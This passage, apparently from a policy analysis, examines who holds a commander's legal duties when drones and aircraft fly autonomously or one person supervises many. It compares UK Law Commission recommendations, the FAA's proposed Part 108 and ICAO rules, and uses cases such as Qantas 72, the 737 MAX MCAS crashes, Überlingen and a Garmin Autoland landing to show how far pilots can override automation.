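The more aircraft one person supervises, the harder the commander's duties can become to perform. Outside the open category, which is for the lowest-risk drone flights, no British rule specifically forbids one person to pilot several aircraft at once, but none clearly allows it. Recommendation 5 would make clear that a remote pilot can pilot several aircraft if the CAA authorises such flights. The Commission hopes that legal certainty will encourage trials, since the CAA needs evidence before it can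 write detailed rules.

The UK Law Commission chose not to recommend a maximum number. More consultation respondents favoured an upper limit than opposed one, but most of those in favour did not ask for a fixed figure, according to the passage quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*. The CAA would continue to set the number case by case in each company's authorisation.

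Some respondents wanted a new legal role, the "flight supervisor", for a person who oversees several automatic flights and steps in only in exceptional cases. The Law Commission rejected this because such a person could override the aircraft and so would already be a remote pilot under the existing definition. Keeping that title also fits the Chicago Convention and the rest of British drone law, and nobody yet has enough experience to define a new role for every kind of flight. A supervisor with a lesser title might have carried lighter duties, and companies would then have had a good reason to give that title to everyone at a console.

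Recommendation 6 deals with aircraft that switch between piloted and autonomous flight. The Commission found very little discussion of this in the industry, so it did not recommend allowing it. If the government does allow it, the rules should set out the conditions for a transfer and say who is legally responsible before, during and after it. Those rules would be fairly easy to write for a planned transfer over an empty field. They would be harder to write for a failed link, because the pilot suddenly loses the ability to intervene. Read literally, the definition would make the rest of that flight autonomous, and the pilot's duties would pass to a company that might not yet know the link had failed.

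### When nobody can intervene

British law already allows some autonomous drone flights with CAA approval. Most would fall into the "specific" category, in which a company needs an operational authorisation based on a risk assessment. Under the regulation, the company must allocate a list of duties that would normally belong to the remote pilot. The Commission thought this would be difficult, because it is not obvious who should have a duty to avoid collisions when nobody can intervene in the flight.

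Recommendation 25 would replace the allocation with a requirement about equipment. The company would have to use an aircraft that can:

- comply with the limits and conditions of its authorisation
- avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft, and discontinue a flight that may endanger other aircraft, people, animals, the environment or property
- obey the limits that apply in designated zones or airspace
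- comply with the company's own procedures
- stay away from places where emergency services are at work, unless they have given permission.

A pilot's duty to avoid collisions during the flight thus becomes a company's duty to choose, before the flight, an aircraft that can avoid them. No aircraft can literally avoid "any risk", so in practice the company would probably have to choose one that meets whatever standard the CAA accepts. The Commission also wants flight recorders to be mandatory on autonomous drones and VTOLs. Investigators will need the recorders more than usual, with no pilot to interview.

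Passenger flights belong to the "certified" category, which has no operational rules yet for autonomous aircraft. The Commission discussed three places where the pilot's duties might go:

| New holder of the duties | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | The company is legally responsible and delegates the practical work to staff or technology | The decision-maker is an organisation |
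| Cabin crew and ground crew | Each answers for part of the job, such as loading or seat belts | Nobody answers for the whole flight |
| A "flight supervisor" unable to intervene | One person answers for pre-flight checks, safety briefings and accident reports | That person cannot change what the aircraft does |

This flight supervisor shares only a name with the rejected role. The job is fair enough if the law limits it to matters that someone on the ground can control, but it would become unfair if prosecutors or the press started treating the supervisor as the captain.

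The Commission broadly preferred to give the commander's duties to the operator, which would also be legally responsible for the overall safety of the flight, so that a single party would answer for all of it. For autonomous drones, the company is already legally responsible for pre-flight checks, whether an employee, a ground handler or a sensor does them. The Commission made no formal recommendation for autonomous passenger flights because it is unclear which safety duties will still apply by the time such flights exist. It does not expect regulators to approve the more advanced uses of artificial intelligence in aircraft for at least a decade.

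### ICAO's rules assume a pilot

International law gives the Commission a practical reason to keep the remote pilot for as long as possible. Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft flying without a pilot needs special permission from each country it crosses, even if its home country allows autonomous flights.

ICAO has since based its detailed rules on a pilot who is not on board. Annex 2 defines a remote pilot as a person whom the operator charges with duties essential to the flight and who handles the controls "as appropriate". This wording allows considerable automation but still requires a person. In July 2024 ICAO published Part IV of Annex 6, its first operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft, which are due to take effect on 26 November 2026. According to the Commission, Part IV covers the certification and training of operators, collision avoidance, emergency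 procedures, and how to establish, maintain and end the control link. An amendment to Annex 8, due to take effect on the same day, covers the airworthiness of the aircraft. The Commission expects Britain to adopt both, so it made no recommendations on these points.

Both sets of standards concern remotely piloted aircraft. A regulator can use them to decide whether a company's control link is good enough, but they do not move the pilot's duties to the company when there is no pilot.

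### The American proposal

The FAA has proposed moving those duties to the operator sooner, and for flights in which people can still intervene. Its current rules for small drones, Part 107, treat command much as the rules for crewed aircraft do. Under eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*, the remote pilot is "directly responsible for and is the final authority as to" the drone's operation. According to the National Academies, to carry out duties such as avoiding a collision, the remote pilot must be able to take direct command even of a fully preprogrammed flight.

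On 7 August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed a new set of rules in the Federal Register, Part 108, to allow routine drone flights beyond the sight of anyone controlling them, including flights for parcel delivery, farm work and surveying. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the drones would fly no higher than 400 feet and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load. The law firm DLA Piper notes in *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) that they could not carry people.

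The FAA's proposed Part 108 drone rules have no remote pilot in command. *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), from the drone news site DroneXL, quotes the agency's reasoning. The FAA argued that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous, and that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention. It therefore proposed to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", in what it called a corporate responsibility model. The company would have to make sure its staff were competent, and the FAA would not license them as pilots.

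Two jobs would replace the pilot's. One is the operations supervisor, who would run the company's whole drone programme and be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safety and security of every drone the company flies. That is nearly the wording of section 91.3, but it would apply to a manager who may not be watching any of the flights. The supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise.

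The flight coordinator oversees the aircraft and intervenes if necessary, but only with simple commands such as a change of speed, height or heading. The FAA would not allow designs that rely on a stick, pedals or a hobbyist's joystick. A coordinator would need five hours' experience on the type of drone within the past year, but not a medical certificate. One coordinator could oversee several aircraft if the manufacturer's instructions allowed it, and the FAA would consider each proposal to do so individually. According to DroneXL, a drone would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions called for one, so it could fly with nobody monitoring it if the FAA accepted instructions that did not.

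In Britain, an employee who can change a drone's height and heading is a remote pilot. Under the FAA's proposal, the same employee would be a coordinator, and a supervisor would have final authority. That authority seems substantial before a flight, when the supervisor can ground the fleet or rewrite a procedure. Once a drone is in the air, the supervisor's authority is almost nominal unless the coordinator has time to ask the supervisor what to do.

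Trade groups and many operators objected that the FAA's Part 108 proposal in effect ruled out direct human control, according to DLA Piper (2025). DroneXL's *FAA Forgot Drone Pilot in Part 108* (2025) proposed keeping the remote pilot in command as the only required role for simple, low-risk flights and dropping the supervisor and coordinator. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* was more sympathetic to the FAA, arguing that crowded airspace cannot absorb thousands of small drones without systems that make decisions in real time with no human involved.

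Both sides have a point, because they are thinking of different kinds of flights. Someone who inspects a roof with one drone can fly it by hand and has good reason to keep that option. A company with hundreds of delivery drones in the air can't hire a pilot for each, and a person supervising ten drones can steer only one of them by hand at a time.

The FAA had not issued a final rule as of 3 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. By law it has until 7 December. In January the agency reopened public comments, but only on right of way and on how aircraft make themselves visible to each other electronically (FAA, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*). On 10 July it sent a final text to the White House office that reviews regulations. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*,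 noted that its substance was not yet public, so the final rule may change or drop the supervisor and coordinator roles the FAA first proposed.

### Ten drones and two alarms

Suppose one employee of a delivery company supervises ten parcel drones over a town. A motor on drone 4 begins to fail, and the drone's software prompts the employee to choose between landing in a car park and landing on a playing field. The employee needs 40 seconds to study the camera images and decide.

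Eight seconds into that, drone 9 reports that an air ambulance has landed at a road accident ahead and prompts the employee to decide whether it should turn back. The drone is 450 metres from the edge of the emergency area and, at 15 metres a second, will reach it in 30 seconds. The employee sees the second alarm but finishes with drone 4 first, by which time drone 9 has been inside the area for two seconds.

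| Scheme | The employee's legal role | Who answers for drone 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Law Commission, if the employee can intervene | Remote pilot of all ten | The remote pilot, with the company answering for its own duties |
| Law Commission, if the employee can only watch | Not a pilot | The company, which should have used a drone able to keep out |
| FAA's proposed Part 108 | Flight coordinator | The company, with its operations supervisor as final authority |
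| FAA's current Part 107 | Remote pilot in command, with a waiver to fly more than one drone | The remote pilot in command |
| ICAO's rules | Remote pilot | The pilot-in-command, for each aircraft separately |

ICAO's standards are meant for larger aircraft than these, so the last row shows only what their logic would imply. Annex 2 assigns duties to the pilot-in-command of "an aircraft", so someone in command of ten would presumably have ten full sets of duties.

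If the employee is a remote pilot, the Commission's scheme produces an uncomfortable result. The employee had the information and a working control, and faced no threat of punishment, but lacked time, which the definition of a remote pilot does not take into account. A court might well be lenient, but the pilot would still have had the duty to keep out of the emergency area. The employee's best chance to use a commander's authority was before take-off, by refusing to supervise ten drones at once.

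The FAA's proposal puts the main responsibility on the people who chose the number ten, which seems fairer. The coordinator's responsibility is less clear. A coordinator who failed to intervene when necessary could still lose their job, even if the company paid the fine.

Whether ten drones are too many for one employee depends mostly on how often they need help. If each of the other nine needs 40 seconds of attention twice an hour, they occupy the employee for 720 seconds in every hour, so about one alarm in five arrives while the employee is busy with another drone. If each needs attention only once in 20 hours, the figure falls to one in 200. This supports the Commission's refusal to recommend a fixed limit. But these figures hold only if alarms come independently, and a sudden squall or a network failure could set off all ten together. A company that asks the CAA for a high number should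 have to show what would happen then, as well as on an average day.

Changing the drone would also solve the problem. If drone 9 stopped and hovered whenever a question went unanswered for ten seconds, it would get 150 metres closer to the helicopter but stay well outside the area. Recommendation 25 would require an autonomous drone to keep out of such an area by itself. The Commission limited that recommendation to autonomous flights, although a pilot with ten drones needs the same protection nearly as much as a company with no pilot.

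### Whether a company can judge a flight

One objection to the operator model is that a company cannot assess a situation in flight as a commander can. The law can treat a company as a person, but its judgement is that of the people who work for it, and none of them can act after take-off on an autonomous flight. Nobody in US Airways' head office could have made Sullenberger's decision to land on the Hudson. Recommendation 25 nevertheless requires an aircraft to recognise when continuing may be dangerous and to stop. This takes a similar judgement, because stopping can also be dangerous. For example, a drone with a failing motor over a motorway may do less harm by flying on.

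The Law Commission accepts part of this argument. It says that many rules of the air do not work for fully autonomous flight because they rely on human judgement, a pilot's discretion or spoken messages. It also wants evidence that autonomous aircraft add no more risk than crewed aircraft doing the same job, and it expects that this will require a great deal of operating data.

Operators have an advantage over captains because they can learn from every flight. An operator that spots a pattern, such as the icing incidents before Air France flight 447, can change its whole fleet in a week, while a captain can change only one flight. The airline did not act in time, but that is a reason to make the operator's duty stricter.

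So the company is probably the better judge of hazards that recur, but it can't have judged one that nobody has seen before, and the response then depends entirely on the software. If the software of a small parcel drone chooses wrongly, usually only the drone and the parcel are lost. A drone near the American limit of 1,320 pounds could kill people in the street, and a VTOL has people inside it. The case for the operator model weakens as aircraft get heavier or carry more people, unless their makers can show that they handle unforeseen hazards at least as well as a crew would.

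A related worry is that the manufacturer makes many of the important decisions when it writes the software. Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, the manufacturer's instructions would even determine whether a person watches the flight. The company operating the drone could refuse to buy it, or could assign someone to watch anyway, but is unlikely to understand the software well enough to know when it should. Making the company responsible gives it a strong reason to ask the manufacturer hard questions, but it still might not understand the answers.

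### Who could still refuse

SOLAS regulation V/34-1 works because it separates the party that wants the voyage from the person who can refuse it. If the operator takes over the commander's duties, it holds both roles. A ground handler who thinks the wind is too strong for the drones can tell a manager, but the manager can launch them anyway because the handler has no final authority to overrule the order.

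A captain's right to refuse a flight exists partly so that nobody can order a crew into danger, and that reason disappears when the aircraft is empty. But a captain's refusal also protects people on the ground, partly because the captain would be in the same crash and so has a personal reason to refuse, which nobody at a drone company has.

Supporters of the operator model can point to other restraints. The CAA sets limits in advance and can withdraw an authorisation, and aviation law already makes carriers pay for most accidents regardless of fault. A limit in software may also be firmer than a captain's refusal. If the authorisation forbids take-off in winds above 25 knots, a drone that meets recommendation 25 will stay on the ground at 26 knots, whereas a captain under pressure from a manager might worry about losing a contract. This is a strong answer where the limit is right, but it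 fails in marginal cases, like that of the captain at the gate who is uneasy about a legal flight, because the drone will still take off at 24 knots.

The operations supervisor in the FAA's proposal could partly fill this gap, as a named person inside the company with final authority over its flights. But the company employs and chooses the supervisor. DroneXL reports that the proposal would forbid anyone to interfere with the people running a flight. If "anyone" includes the employer, this might do for drones some of what V/34-1 does for ships, but the drafters may have been thinking mainly of hostile bystanders.

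In Britain the remote pilot would keep the right to refuse, so only autonomous flights would lack someone with that right. Even so, none of the Commission's 38 recommendations protects a remote pilot whose employer stops offering work after a refusal. Parliament could borrow the wording of V/34-1 for remote pilots. For autonomous flights, it would first have to require each company to appoint someone with the power to ground the aircraft.

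## Can pilots overrule the aircraft's automation, and do they?

A captain can sometimes stop an airliner's automation and fly some other way, but sometimes the automation prevails. This is because the aircraft has several layers of automation, and the pilot has a different way of stopping each one. The captain's final authority is therefore a real power in some situations and responsibility without control in others.

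The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies individual tasks, rather than whole aircraft, by whether a pilot has to supervise the automation and whether the pilot could do the task instead.

| Category | Automation can do the task | Pilot must supervise | Pilot can do the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
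| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

An ordinary autopilot is supervised automation. But if a task is autonomous, the pilot cannot intervene, so the FAA wants the automation to handle every possible condition. The agency also admits that designers struggle to anticipate real operating conditions. Under the framework, when an aircraft meets something unforeseen, the pilot must manage "with the capabilities available to them". The pilot is therefore responsible for dealing with surprises but can use only the controls the designer provided.

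### Autopilot and flight management

A flight management computer stores the route and calculates speeds and altitudes along it, and the autopilot and autothrust follow that plan. The pilot can override the plan by editing the route, dialing in a different heading or altitude, or pressing a button and flying by hand.

Under section 25.1329 of the American certification rules, in eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, each pilot must have a quick way to disengage the autopilot without letting go of the controls, and another on the thrust levers to disengage the autothrust. A distinct sound and a light must warn both pilots when the autopilot disconnects. In normal conditions, disconnecting must not cause more than a minor disturbance to the flight path.

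The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) also covers pilots who override the automation by moving the controls themselves. The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls, and the crew must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force. These standards apply to new designs and significant changes to existing ones.

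An accident at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 shows why pushing on the control column needed a separate rule. The copilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew then engaged the autopilot, and the copilot pushed the control column forward to continue the landing. Pushing did not disconnect that aircraft's autopilot in go-around mode, and the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to raise the nose. The aircraft eventually pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

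A pilot in a modern airliner has good ways to stop the autopilot, but knowing when to stop it is harder, as Billings warned. The Air Current, an aviation news service, cites the 1992 crash of Air Inter flight 148, an early A320, which killed 87 people. The crew probably entered a descent figure while the autopilot was in the wrong mode. They seem to have wanted a 3.3-degree descent angle but got a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, which looked much the same on the panel. Either pilot could have disconnected the autopilot at any moment, but neither realised there was a reason to.

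Section 25.1329 now requires a display of the current mode, and a switch's position does not count as one. The display helps only if pilots look at it. A 2007 study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed and altitude closely but often missed mode changes. The sample was small, but the result fits a common pattern in accidents, in which crews notice that the aircraft is doing something odd before they know why.

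### Limits the pilot can and cannot push through

Fly-by-wire aircraft have a layer of automation below the autopilot that stays on when the pilot flies by hand. The stick or wheel sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Envelope protection works because these computers can limit the pilot's commands.

Airbus (2023) lists limits on the wing's angle to the airflow, speed, pitch, bank and load factor, which is the load the aircraft bears in a manoeuvre as a multiple of its normal weight. Airbus says these protections survive any single failure, but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them. In the handbook chapter *Boeing B-777*, Boeing engineer Gregg Bartley (2001) distinguishes envelope *protection*, which deters a pilot from passing a limit, from envelope *limiting*, which makes passing it impossible. By his definitions, Airbus uses limiting,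 whereas Boeing chose protection for the 777.

| Situation | Airbus fly-by-wire, normal mode | Boeing 777, normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot banks steeply | The A350's computers allow no more than 67 degrees | The wheel becomes much heavier, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further |
| The pilot pulls up hard | The computers stop the load at about 2.5 g | The pilot gets warnings and heavier controls, but can keep pulling |
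| The pilot wants to bypass the computers | No single switch does this | One guarded switch gives direct control |

The last row comes from Aviation Today (1999), which described the dispute between the two camps when the designs were fairly new. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked on aircraft development for the pilots' union ALPA, wanted a button on the Airbus sidestick that would allow an extra half g with each of two presses, up to 3.5 g. Airliners have a structural margin of 50% above their design load, and Rogers thought a pilot about to hit a mountain should be able to use it.

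Supporters of that view cited a China Airlines 747SP that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985. It fell about six miles in two minutes, and the crew pulled more than 5 g during the dive. The forces tore off large parts of the tail, but the crew landed safely at San Francisco. A 2.5 g limit might have stopped them from recovering in time.

John Lauber, who ran an Airbus safety office in Washington, replied that an Airbus would not have entered the dive. As the aircraft slowed, its low-speed protection would have given up altitude to keep flying speed. Lauber also pointed out that few pilots ever experience anything near 2.5 g, even in training, and that another half g could turn an incipient stall into a full one. With hard limits, a pilot facing a mountain can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the aircraft will climb as well as it safely can.

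Lauber's argument is stronger for emergencies that designers have foreseen. A frightened pilot will probably get more performance from an aircraft that cannot stall than from one that needs delicate handling. But Lauber conceded that designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance, and Rogers wanted the button for the ones they had missed.

Airbus says that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. This is good evidence that protection helps, but it does little to show that the limits should be hard, because Airbus's examples of this generation include Boeing's 777 and 787, whose limits pilots can override. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways, including better displays.

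Regulators have knowingly accepted limits that pilots cannot override. When the FAA (2014) approved the A350's load limit, its rules had no standard for software that stops a pilot from deliberately exceeding a limit. The agency noted that some pilots had become used to having spare capacity for extreme emergencies, such as avoiding a collision. It found no safety reason to forbid the design, but required the software to allow at least 2.5 g in normal flight with the flaps retracted. Nobody commented on the proposal. By 2023 the FAA described such limits as a feature of many new airliners.

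On the same day in 2014, the FAA set conditions for the A350's sidesticks, requiring that each pilot be able to correct or override the other's inputs safely. Neither set of conditions gives the pilots a similar way to override the computers that limit them both.

Airbus crews can bypass the limits indirectly. In November 2014, two sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao, and the flight computers responded to a false stall by pushing the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute before the crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back. They eventually regained normal handling by switching off one of the units that supplied the computers with air data, which removed the protection. European regulators then gave all A320-family crews an emergency procedure based on the same idea. The procedure works, but it takes far longer than pressing a button,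 and the pilot has to know it.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was on its way from Singapore to Perth, cruising at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. At 12:40 the autopilot disconnected, and the captain began flying by hand. Two minutes later the nose dropped sharply, although he had not commanded it.

The cause was false data, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains. One of three units that measure the aircraft's speed, attitude and angle to the airflow began sending brief, wildly wrong values. When the flight computers received a bad angle reading, they normally used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. They could not handle several false readings 1.2 seconds apart, and pitched the aircraft down.

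According to the ATSB's preliminary report, *In-flight upset* (2008), the captain pulled back on his sidestick. At first this "seemed to have no effect", but then the aircraft responded and he climbed back the 650 feet it had lost. The computers' command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

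The crew then worked through the fault messages. Following the instructions in one, they switched a flight control computer off, waited five seconds and switched it on again. Soon afterwards the nose dropped a second time, and again the captain's stick had no effect at first. This drop was milder, but the crew could no longer be confident that there would not be another.

A certification rule guarantees a quick autopilot disconnect, but it did not help here because the autopilot was already off. For those two seconds the captain could not change the outcome, because he did not know what was wrong, he had no time to find out, and his stick did not work. This is the clearest example in the aviation record of a commander without control, much clearer than Air France 447, where the aircraft did what the pilots commanded.

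The captain had more authority over the rest of the flight. The crew diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield on the coast. He flew there by hand while warnings kept sounding, and they landed 50 minutes after the first drop. The investigators found the crew's responses timely and appropriate.

The design flaw had affected an aircraft's flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus then changed the software. That record supports hard limits, because pilots who could exceed every limit might well have caused more than one accident in the same number of hours. But because the fault was so rare, nobody could have trained this crew for it.

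On 30 October 2025, another Airbus, a JetBlue A320 cruising on autopilot near Tampa, pitched down for four or five seconds without a pilot's command, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, by the French agency BEA, the autopilot corrected the problem, which probably arose as one flight control computer took over from another. Airbus suggested instead that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computers' data, and airlines worldwide grounded affected aircraft until they were updated. Passengers are suing JetBlue and Airbus, and allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They cite the BEA to dispute the radiation theory, but its note only relays preliminary information from the American authorities.

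### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's policy of letting pilots override the automation did not cover every system it built. The 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software to make the plane feel like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow, this Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time and worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

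Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If the pilot corrected it and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would start again five seconds later. The pilots had several controls that might have stopped it, with very different effects:

| Pilot's action | Effect on MCAS |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autopilot | None, because MCAS worked only with the autopilot off |
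| Pull back on the column | Raised the nose for a time but did not stop the stabiliser, although on earlier 737s it would have interrupted such movement |
| Press the trim switches on the wheel | Stopped and reversed the movement, but MCAS could return five seconds after the pilot let go |
| Use the two cutout switches | Stopped all electric movement of the stabiliser and left the pilots a wheel to turn by hand |
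| Extend the flaps | Stopped it |

Boeing expected pilots to treat a false activation of MCAS like any other runaway of the stabiliser, for which they had a memorised procedure ending with the cutout switches. According to the 2020 report on the aircraft by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing assumed that a pilot would react in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds, and Boeing's engineers judged the result catastrophic. Boeing left MCAS out of the manual that airline pilots used.

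On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column almost from liftoff. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and that the captain kept countering it with the trim switches. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the switches less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

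A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the previous evening. They used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. This shows that pilots could overrule MCAS without knowing that it existed. It also suggests that doing so depended heavily on having someone with free hands and time to think.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 followed part of it, using the cutout switches after MCAS had pushed the nose down twice. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric power back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

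The investigators disagreed about the Ethiopian crew. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 concentrated on MCAS. The American safety board and France's BEA accepted that MCAS was central, but objected that the report paid too little attention to how the pilots had managed thrust and trim. The crew had left the engines at take-off power, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. Both views can be right, because the pilots were technically able to stop MCAS, but had to take the steps in the right order, within seconds, while dealing with other warnings.

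Most of the legal and financial consequences fell on Boeing. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Later that year it accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaching the settlement, but the two reached a new agreement in 2025, and a judge dismissed the charge that November. No court had to consider whether the pilots were at fault, because they had died. Early comments on both crashes, especially in the United States, had questioned their competence.

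Boeing's redesign of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, added safeguards the pilots had lacked. The software now compares two sensors and activates only once for each high reading. It can't move the stabiliser too far for a pilot to control the aircraft by pulling on the column.

### When the collision alarm contradicts the controller

Collision-avoidance equipment raises a different problem, because on most aircraft it only instructs pilots, who are physically able to ignore it. The standard system, TCAS, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If a collision looks likely within roughly 15 to 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend. The systems on two converging aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

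Late on 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet above Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two positions alone while a colleague rested, and some of his equipment was out of use for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb.

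The 757's TCAS issued a command to descend, and its crew obeyed. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system's command was to climb, but the crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend without knowing about either system's command. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 43 seconds after his first instruction. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, many of them schoolchildren.

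Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS order. It also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the more important protection and TCAS as an additional aid, so the captain had some grounds for continuing to descend.

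In November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures so that a pilot who receives a TCAS resolution advisory must follow it immediately, even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path. Japan had asked for clearer rules after a near-collision between two Japan Airlines jets in 2001, in which one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the TCAS advisory.

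Governments, not a manufacturer, narrowed the captain's choice here, and they had a good reason. TCAS works because each crew can rely on the other to obey its instructions. A captain who departs from them on a hunch may fly into an aircraft whose captain is complying. Neither captain can see the whole situation, and they have no time to negotiate. The case for letting captains improvise is strong when an engine explodes, but weak when safety depends on two captains choosing compatible actions.

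The captain may still disregard an instruction from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) if following it would endanger the aircraft, such as by descending towards high ground. Some Airbus aircraft can now fly the TCAS manoeuvre on autopilot, a feature first approved for the A380 in 2009. The captain then supervises the manoeuvre instead of flying it, and the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot.

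### An automatic landing with two pilots awake

Garmin, an American maker of cockpit equipment, designed its Autoland system for aircraft whose pilot has collapsed. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and in some emergencies it starts by itself. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself on the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. More than 2,500 aircraft now have it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), but it has only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

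On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. An emergency descent system and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" on the way.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) includes a statement from the pilots' employer, Buffalo River Aviation, that they were not incapacitated. The company says they decided to leave the system engaged and stood ready to take over if it malfunctioned. It says they did so because of cloud, mountains, icing, an unexplained loss of pressure and the system's all-or-nothing design. It also cites the pilots' emergency authority under section 91.3.

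Radio calls heard by other pilots are independent evidence that at least one pilot was conscious. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot flying nearby, told AIN that he heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The Air Current reports that another pilot in the area recorded a crew member saying they could use only that frequency. That restriction helps explain why the FAA's first statement, quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, said the pilot had lost communication with controllers.

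So the crew were probably able to fly and chose not to. The account of their reasons comes from a company with an interest in defending them, and the pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current wrote about the flight. The FAA opened an investigation but had published no findings by early December 2026.

According to the company, the pilots were exercising their final authority when they left Autoland in control. They could have cancelled it at any time. But the approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although the FAA told The Air Current that a partly incapacitated pilot may also use it. American rules require pilots to follow the manual's limits, so the crew would have needed the emergency exception in section 91.3, and it is debatable whether this emergency required two capable pilots to let software land the aircraft.

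The pilots also lacked information about what they were supervising. Garmin persuaded regulators to certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system, because an aircraft with no conscious pilot is likely to crash anyway. The manual does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. The crew also had to accept everything the system did or cancel all of it, so they could not change the radio frequency themselves while Autoland kept flying.

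Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, said the company was learning from the event. The Air Current thinks that if the landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using the system, whether or not they had been told enough to supervise it. That seems right, and it is a milder version of Elish's moral crumple zone because these pilots had a real choice between flying the aircraft themselves and watching the system do it.

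### How often pilots step in

Most of these events are accidents, so counts from ordinary flights are needed to show how often pilots intervene, but good ones are scarce.

The best-known review came from a joint FAA and industry working group on flight path management, which included manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions and reported in September 2013. The group drew on accident and incident reports, pilots' confidential reports, interviews, and trained observers' notes from the cockpits of more than 9,000 ordinary flights. It found that pilots frequently deal with risks that the rest of the system leaves to them, but that they sometimes rely too much on automation and may be reluctant to intervene. In about two-thirds of the accidents and major incidents it examined, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the flight computers.

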